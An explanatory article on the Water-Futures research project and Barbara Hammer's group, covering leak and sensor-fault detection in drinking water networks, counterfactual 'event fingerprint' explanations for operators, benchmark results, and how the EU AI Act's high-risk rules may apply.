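# Barbara Hammer and the Water-Futures project: trustworthy machine learning for drinking water networks

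## The project, its four leaders and what they ask of AI in the water supply

Water-Futures is a six-year research project on how cities should design, monitor and run their drinking water systems. The European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, pays for it through a Synergy Grant, which supports teams of two to four researchers on projects that none of them could carry out alone. One of the four leaders is Barbara Hammer, professor of machine learning at Bielefeld University in Germany. Her group works on the project's machine learning, such as programs that detect leaks from sensor readings and show waterworks staff which readings triggered the alarm.

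The grant, number 951424, has a budget of 9,982,320 euros and runs from 1 August 2021 to 31 July 2027, with the University of Cyprus as host. These details come from *"Water-Futures" Smart Water Futures*, a page from AE4RIA, the research alliance founded by Phoebe Koundouri, another of the leaders. Bielefeld University's announcement of the award, *European Funding Worth Millions for Bielefeld Computer Scientist*, gives Bielefeld's share as about 2.4 million euros and the call's success rate as 8 per cent.

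The team makes its case for the project on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. It argues that cities have mostly laid new pipes in response to crises and urgent needs, because planners had no good way to allow for distant and uncertain changes in a city and its demand for water. The team expects the world to have 9.7 billion people by 2050, 70 per cent of them in cities, as the climate gets harder to predict. This is called deep uncertainty, which means that planners do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely each possible future is.

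The four leaders work in different fields. Marios Polycarpou is a control engineer who directs the KIOS research centre at the University of Cyprus and works on fault diagnosis and adaptive control. Dragan Savić heads KWR, a Dutch water research institute, and is professor of hydroinformatics (computing applied to water engineering) at the University of Exeter. Koundouri is an economist at the Athens University of Economics and Business. The Water-Futures website lists explainability and learning with drift (learning from data whose source changes over time) among Hammer's interests.

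The project's four research themes follow roughly the same lines. KWR's *Water certainty in an uncertain future*, an undated report on a meeting of the partners, describes them:

- Long-term design, including plans that a city can build in stages and change along the way, and the control of biofilms, the layers of microbes that grow inside pipes. Savić wants designs that "perform well over many unexpected futures" instead of one optimal plan for a single future.
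- Monitoring and control in real time, which covers the diagnosis of events such as leaks and the regulation of water quality.
- Explainable and unbiased machine learning to support decisions. This is Hammer's theme.
- Economics and human behaviour. Koundouri's team studies the preferences of managers and consumers so that the planning models can take account of them.

The team plans to release its methods as an open-source toolbox and apply them to three kinds of water system: one that is mature and stable, one that is mature but growing fast, and a fairly new one in a developing country, where supply is intermittent and losses are high.

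### How a water distribution network works

A water distribution network is the set of pipes, junctions, pumps, valves, tanks and reservoirs that carry drinking water to users. How the water moves depends on demand, the amount users draw at a given moment, which varies with the hour, the day of the week, the season, the weather and holidays. Flow is the volume of water that passes through a pipe in a given time, and in many pipes it can change direction as demand shifts. Pumps and raised tanks supply the pressure that pushes the water along, and friction in the pipes reduces it. In fast-moving water, the pressure lost to friction grows roughly with the square of the flow, so doubling the flow through a pipe roughly quadruples the loss.

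A leak acts like a tap that is never turned off. The pipes that feed it carry extra water and lose more pressure to friction, so sensors at junctions near the leak and beyond it read lower than they otherwise would. High water use on a busy morning also lowers the readings. Ordinary changes in demand can easily hide a small leak, so a detector needs an estimate of the expected pressure at that moment before it can treat a reading as low.

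More sensors would help, but water utilities have few of them. They are expensive and hard to install, since someone usually has to dig to reach the pipe, according to *Challenges, Methods, Data* (Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine learning in water networks from Hammer's group. Smart meters in homes could measure demand directly, but cost and privacy concerns keep utilities from installing them everywhere.

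Researchers also have trouble getting the data that sensors do record. Vaquet and colleagues write that real measurements are hard to collect and often not public. Even a utility that shares its data can rarely tell exactly when a small leak began, and without that date nobody can work out how late a detector was. Security is very likely one reason for the secrecy. A map of a city's pipes and sensors would help anyone who wanted to poison the supply or destroy part of it, two dangers the survey stresses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention that contracts with operators of critical infrastructure already often restrict what outsiders may learn about operations.

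Most tests run on simulated networks. The standard simulator, EPANET, computes pressures and flows from a description of the pipes and the demand, and the researcher decides where and when a pipe starts to leak. Hammer and Polycarpou's groups have built software to make such simulations easier for people who know AI but not hydraulics. *A Toolbox for Supporting Research on AI in Water Distribution Networks* (Artelt, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python package that generates hydraulic and water quality scenarios and gives access to common tests for event detection.

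The project's experiments often use two simulated networks. Hanoi is small, with 32 nodes and 34 pipes. L-Town has 785 nodes and 909 pipes and is much closer to the network of a real town. Vaquet and colleagues observe that researchers often test leak detectors on very small networks with strongly simplified demand, sometimes just a smooth, repeating curve. That makes the problem easier, because demand is what hides a leak. Their own comparison includes only methods that had been tested on a larger network with realistic demand or on real measurements. Eight of the 14 methods used L-Town. A good score on L-Town is better evidence than a good score on Hanoi, but its data still come from a simulator and contain only the faults and oddities that somebody thought to include.

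### What Hammer asks of AI

In Bielefeld University's announcement of the grant, Hammer said that people must be able to understand the decisions of technical systems, and that the systems should therefore explain the models and calculations behind their forecasts. She gave the example of a waterworks operator, who should not have to "rely blindly" on the computer and could use the extra information to reach their own decision. The announcement is undated, but the grant belongs to the European Research Council's 2020 call.

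In an article that Bielefeld University published on 28 March 2022, she said that technology has to provide explanations because people, "for example, engineers or politicians", make the decisions in the end. She said a program can point to the cause of a problem by showing which factors would have to change for the problem to go away. If a program detects that a neighbourhood has no water, for instance, it could look for connections with other changes, such as a rust spot on a certain pipe or low pressure somewhere else, and people could use these to work out a remedy. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and the group's later work on alarms builds on it.

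The example slightly overstates what a model can explain, because pressure sensors do not detect rust. A model that has only pressure readings can show which readings would have had to be different for its output to change, but someone who knows the network still has to trace the problem to the pipe. Operators mostly want an explanation of what happened in the ground rather than of the model's output.

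Hammer and Polycarpou also differ somewhat in emphasis. At the partners' meeting that KWR reported on, Polycarpou said that one aim was to help automate water systems, and that future networks would provide "real-time recommendations and decisions" to operators and policymakers. A recommendation leaves the operator in charge, as Hammer wants, but a decision that a controller carries out within seconds does not, even if it is explained afterwards. The two positions are compatible if the team limits automatic control to routine matters and leaves unusual events to people, but someone has to decide what counts as routine.

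Her third demand is that AI systems stay reliable over time. Hammer coordinates SAIL, a research network in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia that started in August 2022 and studies AI systems over their whole life cycle. In *Smart systems must become sustainable and safe*, an interview with Metzen dated 26 September 2023, she said that developers had concentrated on the technical side of introducing a system and paid less attention to what happens once people live with it. One of her examples is a care bed that responds to spoken commands, which may work well in the laboratory but fail patients with Alzheimer's disease because the software recognises their speech less well. She said that models in industry have to keep working reliably when the data change and become scarcer.

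SAIL deals with healthcare and factories, and Hammer did not mention water in the interview, but the demand for long-term reliability applies fairly easily to water networks. Pipes last for decades. Over that time a city adds districts, its inhabitants change their habits and its sensors age, so a model trained on last year's readings can go wrong while the water system itself is fine. Such changes in the process that produces the data are called concept drift. A leak is also a form of concept drift, so a detector has to react to some changes and adapt to others, which makes long-term reliability harder here than in many other uses of machine learning.

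More recently Hammer has turned to the explanations themselves. RC Trust (2025), a German research centre for trustworthy data science, announced a lecture by her for 11 December 2025 on when one can trust an explanation. The organisers write that it remains unclear what information current methods provide, why different methods give different results for the same model, and how far people can rely on them. They list uniqueness (several explanations may fit the same output) and plausibility among the problems, and name critical infrastructure as one area where these problems occur. This complicates her statements of 2020 and 2022. If two methods give an operator different reasons for the same alarm, having an explanation does not yet free the operator from blind trust, because the operator may now be trusting the explanation blindly instead of the alarm.

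### What European law requires

Much of what Hammer asks for also appears in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. They are voluntary, but the EU has since adopted a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

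The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. They must address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, and make human oversight possible. Vaquet and colleagues write as if such duties covered AI in water networks generally. They reason that because the networks are critical infrastructure, AI methods for them must be safe, robust, explainable and fair, and must respect human agency.

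That is sensible as a research programme but too broad as a reading of the law. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI in the water supply only where the provider intends it as a "safety component". A program that schedules pumps to save electricity would normally fall outside the list, even though it works inside critical infrastructure.

It is less clear whether a leak detector is covered. The European Commission reads the term narrowly in the draft guidelines it published for consultation in May 2026. The system must itself protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevent harm to people or damage to property. Systems that only inform, support or optimise do not count. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm anyway. The duties apply only if the system is for a water utility that a member state has formally identified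 as a critical entity.

A detector that only advises an operator can still be classed as high-risk. In its draft, the European Commission states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by putting a person in the loop. The Commission also counts detecting dangerous situations as a possible safety function, and gives abnormal behaviour in the operation of the infrastructure as an example.

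The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page with worked examples for each sector, gives mixed guidance on whether an advisory leak detector is high-risk. It classes an AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in water pressure monitoring as high-risk, which comes close to the project's own approach, in which a trained model predicts what a sensor should read. But the page has no example of an advisory leak detector, and its electricity examples are difficult to reconcile. A system that finds anomalies in grid data and supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns is high-risk, but one that finds anomalies for a human operator to check is not, because it only enriches the operator's decision. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage as one precaution among several is not high-risk either.

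A July 2026 amendment to the Act gives more weight to what the provider says the system is for. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or service efficiency do not have a safety function. However, the new definition still covers components whose failure would endanger health and safety.

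On this wording, a company that offers a leak detector to reduce water losses, for use alongside a utility's existing alarms, can probably stay out of the high-risk class, because a failure would leave the utility no worse off than before it bought the detector. A company that offers the same model to warn of bursts that could flood a street, or to replace physical pressure sensors, probably cannot if the customer is a critical entity. The same algorithm could therefore be high-risk or not depending on the use it is offered for, and the presence of an operator would not decide the matter. A court might see it differently, and the Commission wrote its draft before the definition changed.

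None of these duties apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Water-Futures will end four months before the new date. Its experimental detectors would come under these duties only once somebody put them on the market or into service. A provider that does so before December 2027 may go on supplying the same model without the new duties unless its design changes significantly. A detector that has to be retrained as its network changes could lose this exemption if retraining counts as such a change.

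## Detecting a leak from pressure sensors

A low pressure reading can come from a leak or from high morning demand. The detectors that Hammer's group studies are designed to distinguish the two by comparing sensors with each other. For each sensor, a trained model called a virtual sensor predicts the pressure from the other sensors' readings. When demand is high, the readings fall together in a pattern the models have learned, and the predictions fall with them. A leak disturbs the pattern, so the gap between measured and predicted pressure grows.

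### The standard procedure

Strotherm and Hammer (2024), in *Fairness-Enhancing Ensemble Classification in Water Distribution Networks*, set out the usual version step by step:

1. Collect pressure readings from a period without leaks.
2. Train a virtual sensor for each location j by linear regression. Its inputs are the recent average pressures p̄ₖ at all the other sensors k, here over three readings taken ten minutes apart. The prediction is p̂ⱼ = b + Σ wₖp̄ₖ, and training sets the constant b and the weights wₖ.
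3. At each new time step, compute the residual rⱼ = |pⱼ − p̂ⱼ|, where pⱼ is the measured pressure.
4. Give each sensor a threshold θⱼ. One option, described in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025), is a value slightly above the largest residual in a fault-free period.
5. Raise an alarm if rⱼ > θⱼ for at least one sensor.

The numbers in this example are invented, and pressures are in metres of water (10 metres is about 1 bar). Suppose training produced the formula p̂ = 0.1 + 0.5 × A + 0.5 × C for sensor B, and pressures have been steady long enough for the averages to equal the current readings.

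| Sensor | Measured | Predicted | Residual | Threshold | Above threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.0 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| B | 47.2 | 48.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 44.0 | 43.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |

Sensor B triggers the alarm. A and C read slightly higher than predicted, because their virtual sensors use B's low reading as an input. A leak therefore distorts the predictions as well as the measurements. If a leak lowered all three readings in the same proportions as a busy morning does, there would be almost no residual to detect.

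Now suppose a smaller leak produces a residual of only 0.5 at B. The threshold of 0.6 misses it, but lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it. If B's residual also passes 0.4 six times in an ordinary month, the lower threshold would also cause six false alarms in that month.

False alarms also add up across sensors. If 29 independent sensors each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77 per cent. The true figure is lower because real sensors in one network are far from independent. Melnikov, Dorofieiev and colleagues (2025), in *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies*, still found it well above 5 per cent when they simulated L-Town. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of sensors overcorrected and made the detector less sensitive. They prefer a single number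 for the whole network, Hotelling's T², which measures how far the readings are from their normal average, allowing for how they usually vary together. It needs only one threshold, and its false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5 per cent.

Strotherm and Hammer tested the version with one threshold per sensor on the Hanoi network. Accuracy rose from 62 per cent for the smallest leaks, with a hole 5 centimetres wide, to 88 per cent for 15-centimetre holes, though detection worked better in some parts of the network than in others. These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Strotherm and Hammer chose the thresholds by hand for each leak size to bring accuracy on the test data close to its maximum. A utility cannot do that because it does not know the size of its next leak.

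### Linear regression or a graph neural network

Linear regression needs past pressure readings but no map of the pipes, and its weights show how much each sensor contributes to a prediction. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis* uses it instead of more complex graph models because it is simple and works well for this purpose.

In *SAM-kNN Regressor for Online Learning in Water Distribution Networks* (2022), linear regression missed the leak in all five scenarios. Two methods that predict from the most similar past readings found every leak, although one of them, SAM-kNN, also raised between 3 and 48 false alarms per scenario of about 23,000 readings. According to the paper, a linear model is too simple for the hydraulics. However, a later study of L-Town, described below, found that linear models predicted missing sensor values much better than the nearest-neighbour method did. More accurate predictions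 do not necessarily improve detection, because a virtual sensor that stays accurate during a leak leaves no residual.

A graph neural network does use the map. It stores a set of numbers for each junction and repeatedly updates them using those of neighbouring junctions, so information spreads along the pipes. It can then estimate pressure where there is no sensor. But it needs the network's layout and, as Vaquet and colleagues note in their survey, more sensors than most utilities have.

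*Algorithm-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Leakage Detection and Localization* (2024), by another group, illustrates the gain. One model estimates the current pressures from current readings, and a second predicts them from earlier readings. The method takes the difference between the two estimates at every junction and compares these differences at the two ends of each pipe. If the moving average passes a threshold, the method raises an alarm and identifies the suspected pipe.

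Ashraf, Strotherm and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Water Distribution Systems*, built their graph network for a different job. It is a fast substitute for the EPANET simulator and does not detect leaks by itself. Its inputs are the demand at every junction, the water level at the reservoirs, and the length, diameter and roughness of every pipe. From these it works out the flow q in each pipe and the head h at each junction, which is the pressure plus the elevation. Two laws link them:

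- At each junction, the water flowing in equals the water flowing out plus the demand.
- Along a pipe from v to u, friction reduces the head by hᵥ − hᵤ = r · sgn(q) · |q|^1.852, where r depends on the pipe.

The first part of the model, the graph network, estimates flows that fit the demands. Many sets of flows would fit, so the second part, which has no trainable weights, works outwards from the reservoirs, using the friction law to compute the heads, and then recomputes the flows from those heads. The model repeats both parts several times. Training penalises differences between the two sets of flows, and between the demands they imply and the true demands, so it requires no examples of correct pressures.

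On one district of L-Town with 93 junctions, it computed 20,160 network states in 11 seconds, while EPANET took 1,380 seconds. Its heads differed from EPANET's by 0.005 per cent on average, or about a centimetre of water, and its flows by 0.3 per cent. The average flow error was larger on some other networks, up to 4.7 per cent.

In most cities this model could not serve as a virtual sensor, because utilities do not know the demand at every junction in real time. It could be more useful for planning, or for locating leaks by simulating many possible ones. The first version also left out pumps and valves. Ashraf, Artelt and Hammer (2025), in *Scalable and Robust Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Water Distribution Systems*, added pumps and pressure-reducing valves and extended the method to larger networks. They also wrote that the 2024 model performed poorly on inputs unlike its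 training data, whereas the original paper had reported good results for changes of about 30 per cent in demand and 10 per cent in pipe diameter.

### What makes a detector unreliable

One problem is that a leak may be far from any sensor. According to Melnikov and colleagues, usually only 3 to 7 per cent of junctions have sensors. In *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025), Li, Malialis and colleagues at Polycarpou's centre in Cyprus simulated a blocked pipe in Hanoi, which changes pressures much as a large leak does. Detectors at two junctions flagged all 1,000 time steps of the blockage, while those at two others flagged none.

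Several simultaneous leaks are even harder to detect. A large leak can hide a small one nearby, and an unrepaired leak keeps the alarm on. When Melnikov and colleagues tested their method on L-Town's industrial district, it detected a slowly growing leak in January 2018, and the alarm then stayed on until the end of 2019. They had to retrain the model to treat that leak as normal before they could find the later ones.

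A model trained in winter may raise false alarms in summer, an example of concept drift. Retraining the model on recent data is also the obvious remedy for this, but if those data contain an undiscovered leak, the model learns to treat the leak as normal.

### Leaks as concept drift

In their survey, Vaquet and colleagues argue that all the leak detectors they reviewed are drift detectors. Some detect drift indirectly, through the errors of a predictive model, as the standard procedure does. Others compare older and newer measurements directly. Vaquet and colleagues are sceptical of the indirect method because a model's errors can stay small when the data change and can grow for reasons unrelated to a leak.

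In *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024) tested both routes on the largest district of L-Town, which has 661 junctions and 29 pressure sensors. They simulated a year of readings at 15-minute intervals, with one leak per run. They placed leaks of four sizes, from 7 to 19 millimetres across, at every pipe in turn.

For the indirect route, they trained models on two leak-free weeks and measured how well the prediction errors separated readings with a leak from readings without one. A score of 1 means some threshold separates them perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models that forecast the next reading from earlier ones did badly at every leak size. Models that predicted one sensor from the others, as virtual sensors do, scored reasonably well for leaks of about 15 to 19 millimetres but barely above chance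 for small ones, because they still predicted well when there was a small leak.

This is strong evidence against setting a threshold on single readings, but weaker evidence against using residuals in general. The models stayed fixed during the year, and the threshold was applied to each 15-minute reading separately. A detector that adds up small residuals over several days could detect a persistent leak that no single reading reveals. Several of the L-Town methods in the group's survey add up deviations in this way.

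The direct route compared two adjacent one-week windows. With one-day windows, the difference between weekdays and weekends looked like drift, and with windows of two weeks or more, the change of season had a larger effect than the leak. One-week windows cancel out daily and weekly patterns and are short enough to limit the effect of the seasons.

The best method, D3, trains a classifier to tell the older week's readings from the newer week's. If the classifier does better than chance, something has changed. When the newer week began exactly when the leak did, D3 reliably detected even 7-millimetre leaks. Three days after a leak began, most of the methods gave reasonable scores for all but the smallest leaks, which the linear version of D3 could detect after five days. That version gave a usable signal for large leaks after one day.

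The direct route needs no leak-free history, which helps utilities with old pipes. But D3 only detects that something has changed, so a public holiday or a newly adjusted valve would also trigger a detection. It is probably also less good at detecting leaks that grow over several months, because each week looks much like the one before. The study did not test this, since its leaks did not grow.

Li and colleagues in the Cyprus group use drift in almost the opposite way. They want an alarm for blockages and treat background leakage as drift, to which the detector should adapt. Each sensor has its own neural network, which compresses recent readings and reconstructs them; a large reconstruction error suggests a blockage. Two further tests check for lasting changes in the data, and the system retrains the network when either test detects drift.

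They tested the system on a simulated year in two networks, Hanoi and the larger Zhi Jiang, which is based on a real network in China. Each simulation included two blockages and one long leak. They scored the detector with the G-mean, which combines the share of blocked time steps it flags with the share of normal ones it doesn't flag. A perfect score is 1. The score stayed above 0.9 in Hanoi and above 0.7 in Zhi Jiang, dipping when the leak began and ended and recovering after retraining. These scores are for junctions downstream of the blockage, where it is easiest to detect.

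The leak that the system adapted to in the Hanoi network came from a hole 8.9 centimetres wide. Strotherm and Hammer counted holes of 5 to 15 centimetres in the same network as leaks a detector should find. A utility using the Cyprus system would therefore also have to send its drift alarms to an operator. Otherwise the system would adapt to a serious leak and the utility would keep losing water.

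The same group applied a similar design to water quality. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, used chlorine sensors to detect arsenite in the water and treated small sensor offsets as drift. When they tried to locate the contamination, false positives (122 to 266 per scenario) outnumbered false negatives (7 to 34), and they suspect the drift was the cause.

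### The BattLeDIM benchmark

The most widely used benchmark is BattLeDIM, the Battle of the Leakage Detection and Isolation Methods, a competition held in 2020. Its organisers simulated two years of sensor data for L-Town. The 18 teams received details of 14 leaks in 2018 for training and had to find 23 in 2019, four of which had continued from 2018. A detection counted only if the team placed the leak within 300 metres of its true position. The best solutions reached only half of the theoretical optimum.

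Melnikov and colleagues found 16 of the 23 leaks with one false alarm. In their comparison, a 2025 method by Barros and colleagues found 17 with two false alarms, and the best competition entry they included found 15 with four. Their own method found leaks sooner than the Barros method, missing 14,736 leak-hours against 18,035 (a leak-hour is one leak running undetected for one hour). Both groups had an easier task than the competitors, because the answers for 2019 were already public.

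How quickly a leak developed affected its detection more than anything else. In L-Town's largest district, the method of Melnikov and colleagues detected all seven sudden leaks of 2019 within about half a day, although it placed one of them too far from its true position. It detected only four of the nine leaks that grew gradually, and detection took between 6 and 21 days.

These results are hard to compare directly with the Bielefeld drift study because BattLeDIM has overlapping leaks, gradual leaks and repairs, all of which the drift study left out. The leak sizes are similar. At ordinary pressures, the drift study's holes of 7 and 19 millimetres lose roughly 3 and 20 cubic metres of water an hour, while the BattLeDIM leaks reached between 5 and 35. The drift detectors' good scores on small leaks are promising, but they may not carry over to BattLeDIM.

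### From detecting a leak to locating it

An alarm shows only that there is a leak somewhere in the network. Most methods for locating it simulate leaks at many positions and select the position whose simulated pressures best match the measured ones. This requires much more information than detection does. According to the survey by Vaquet and colleagues, the six leading BattLeDIM methods they reviewed all required an exact map of the network and real-time demand data.

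Pressure readings alone locate a leak less precisely. In the drift study, Vaquet and colleagues picked the sensor whose readings had changed most clearly from one week to the next. On average, that sensor was 1.2 times as far from the leak as the nearest sensor for 19-millimetre leaks, and 2.6 times as far for 7-millimetre leaks. They picked it using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks each sensor separately, because D3 tests all the sensors together. However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was weaker than D3 at detecting small leaks.

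A rough location may be enough, because repair crews can find the exact spot with acoustic equipment. *Two Phases Leakage Detection Strategy Supported by DMAs* (Messa, Acconciaioco and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on this idea. It uses two real networks in Apulia, in southern Italy, where meters measure the flow into each district. The method first identifies the district with the leak, then lists its pipes in the order crews should inspect them. Night-time data suit the first step, when pressure is high and background leakage is easier to measure. Daytime data suit the second, because higher consumption makes the pressure drop around a leak larger.

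Researchers have also begun testing leak diagnosis against real repair records. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) reports tests on all 33 BattLeDIM leaks and 194 work orders from a real city, using a system that can decline to give a diagnosis.

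## Explaining an alarm to the operator

When a threshold detector raises an alarm, the operator learns which residuals were too large but not why. The cause may be a leak, a broken sensor or an unusually busy morning, and someone has to decide whether to send out a crew. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, a joint paper by Hammer's and Polycarpou's groups, starts from the concern that operators will disregard such alarms and rely on their own experience. It argues that people who cannot see the reasons for an algorithm's output tend to overestimate how many events it misses, because losses weigh more heavily with them than gains. The paper cites general research on loss aversion, not observations of waterworks staff, so this claim is plausible but untested in this setting, and operators might just as easily trust a detector too much.

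### Counterfactual explanations

The paper's remedy is to give each alarm a counterfactual explanation of the kind Hammer described in 2022, stated as the smallest change to a model's input that would have changed its output. Its example is a rejected loan application. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 500 dollars more a month and had not had a second credit card. Formally, for a model h and an input x, the explanation is the altered input x′ that minimises

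ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · d(x′, x)

Here y′ is the output the user wanted, ℓ measures how far the model's output is from it, d measures how far x′ is from x, and C sets the weight of d.

A leak detector is harder to explain than a loan decision because it consists of many models. L-Town's largest district needs 29 virtual sensors, each of which could have its own counterfactual. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, tested whether separate explanations were enough. They simulated 434 three-month periods in that district, each with one sensor fault, and the detector raised its first alarm after one or two time steps. They suspected the sensor with the largest proposed change.

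The method found the faulty sensor in 97 per cent of cases when a single counterfactual had to satisfy all the virtual sensors together, but never when each virtual sensor had its own counterfactual and the method chose the sensor most often identified as faulty. The separate counterfactuals changed very few readings, but nearly all of them pointed to the same wrong sensor. This is probably because the smallest change that shifts one prediction is a change to the input with the largest weight, whether or not that input is faulty. An explanation can therefore be simple and mathematically correct but still send a technician to the wrong place.

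### Computing an event fingerprint

The 2025 paper turns the single shared counterfactual into a picture for the operator, the event fingerprint. It shows, sensor by sensor, the changes to the readings that would have prevented the alarm:

1. Keep an archive of readings from a period without leaks or faults.
2. When an alarm sounds, compare the current readings x with each archived record x′ by adding up the differences, Σ|x′ⱼ − xⱼ|.
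3. Choose the record with the smallest total for which every virtual sensor stays within its threshold, |pⱼ − p̂ⱼ(x′)| ≤ θⱼ.
4. Subtract the current readings from that record. The result, x′ − x, is the fingerprint.

Searching only the archive rules out impossible answers such as negative pressures.

The published formula replaces only the earlier readings, which the virtual sensors use to make their predictions, and leaves pⱼ at its latest measured value. If a sensor loses power and reads zero, no fault-free record can satisfy the condition, because none would lead its virtual sensor to predict a pressure near zero. The 2022 version avoided this problem by allowing violations at a penalty. The example below replaces the whole record, including the latest measurements, and so produces fingerprints like those in the paper.

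In the earlier three-sensor example, B read 47.2 metres and its virtual sensor predicted 48.1. Suppose B is faulty and the archive has two records, both within all thresholds. One is from a quiet hour, when A, B and C read 52.0, 48.0 and 43.9 metres, and the other is from a busy morning, when they read 50.0, 46.1 and 42.0. The quiet hour differs from the current readings by 0.9 metres in total and the busy morning by 5.1, so the search selects the quiet hour. It also selects the quiet hour in the second case in the table, a leak near B.

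| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest fault-free record | 52.0 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| Readings with a fault in sensor B | 52.0 | 47.2 | 44.0 |
| Fingerprint of the fault | 0.0 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Readings with a leak near B | 51.5 | 46.8 | 43.3 |
| Fingerprint of the leak | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.6 |

A sensor fault does not affect the water, so A and C read much as they would on a normal day and only B has to change. A leak lowers the real pressure at all three sensors, most of all at B. In the paper's examples from the Hanoi network, the largest change was also at the faulty sensor or, when there was a leak, at the sensor nearest to it. The leak also required changes at other sensors.

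The contrast is only a matter of degree, and a small leak right beside one sensor could easily resemble a fault. The fingerprint also depends on the utility's archived records. If none comes from a day with similar demand, the fingerprint will include the difference in demand, which the operator may mistake for an effect of the leak.

### Leak or sensor fault

A classifier then uses the fingerprint to distinguish leaks from sensor faults. Since utilities have few labelled examples of either, the framework trains it on events simulated in a digital model of the network. The paper tries two kinds of classifier. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to the values, and a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the labels of the most similar fingerprints in its training data.

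To explain this diagnosis, the system finds the most similar stored fingerprint that has the other diagnosis and subtracts the current fingerprint from it. If the closest sensor-fault fingerprint to the leak above is the one in the table, the differences are −0.5 at A, −0.4 at B and −0.7 at C. The operator can see from these that the diagnosis depends mostly on A and C. Unlike the label "leak" alone, this gives an operator who knows that C has been unreliable since its last repair a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

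### The two experiments

The researchers simulated four types of sensor fault: noise far above the device's specification, a power failure that makes the sensor read zero, an offset proportional to the true pressure, and a drift that raises the reading until it reaches a maximum. The 2022 study had also included a constant offset.

The Hanoi network had four pressure sensors and one flow sensor. There were 204 leak scenarios and 52 sensor-fault scenarios, each lasting three months. The digital model used for training differed from the simulated "real" network by up to 5 per cent in pipe parameters and 10 per cent in demand.

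In the harder L-Town test, the researchers trained the classifier on 534 leak and 377 sensor-fault scenarios with artificial demand, then tested it on 35 leaks and 377 sensor faults in an altered network with realistic, noisy demand and some valves closed. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of classifier on the raw residuals. The table gives recall, the share of events of each type that the classifier labelled correctly once the detector had raised an alarm.

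| Network and classifier | Event | From fingerprints | From raw residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, decision tree | Small leaks | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Hanoi, decision tree | Sensor faults | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Hanoi, nearest neighbour | Small leaks | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hanoi, nearest neighbour | Sensor faults | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| L-Town, decision tree | Small leaks | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| L-Town, decision tree | Sensor faults | 0.95 | 0.96 |
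| L-Town, nearest neighbour | Small leaks | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| L-Town, nearest neighbour | Sensor faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row's perfect score for small leaks is misleading, because that decision tree labelled almost everything a leak, including most of the sensor faults. A fault can look like a leak because one low reading also produces residuals at the other sensors, as in the three-sensor example. This probably matters more in Hanoi, where each prediction depends on only a few sensors.

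The most impressive result is the score of 0.91 against 0.32 for small leaks on L-Town, because the test network differed from the training network. But there were only 35 test leaks of all sizes, and the scores seem to be based on alarms rather than leaks. With raw residuals, the decision tree scored 0.32, 0.88 and 0.91 for small, medium and large leaks but 0.89 overall, so small leaks must have contributed very little to the overall score. The small-leak score is therefore probably based on repeated alarms from a few leaks.

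The gap on L-Town nearly vanished with nearest-neighbour classifiers. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis* suggests that this type of classifier memorises its training data instead of learning a general rule, and recommends the decision tree, which also needs less computation. The memorising explanation is not very convincing, because a classifier that had only memorised one network should have done badly on the altered one. A simpler explanation is that the raw residuals on L-Town contain most of the information needed to tell leaks from faults, and that a decision tree uses it poorly. If so, the case for fingerprints on L-Town depends less on accuracy than on whether operators understand them better. On Hanoi, fingerprints improved accuracy with both classifiers.

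In this paper's detection results, true and false positives add up to 1, as do false and true negatives. The 2022 paper has the same pattern. Usually, true positives and false negatives add up to 1, because a detector either catches a real event or misses it. The positives here are probably shares of all alarms, and the negatives shares of all readings without an alarm. If so, the "true positive" figure of 0.58 for small leaks on L-Town means that 42 per cent of the alarms in those scenarios were false, not that the detector found 58 per cent of small leaks. The paper also gives detection delays without a unit, although small leaks clearly took much longer to detect than large ones.

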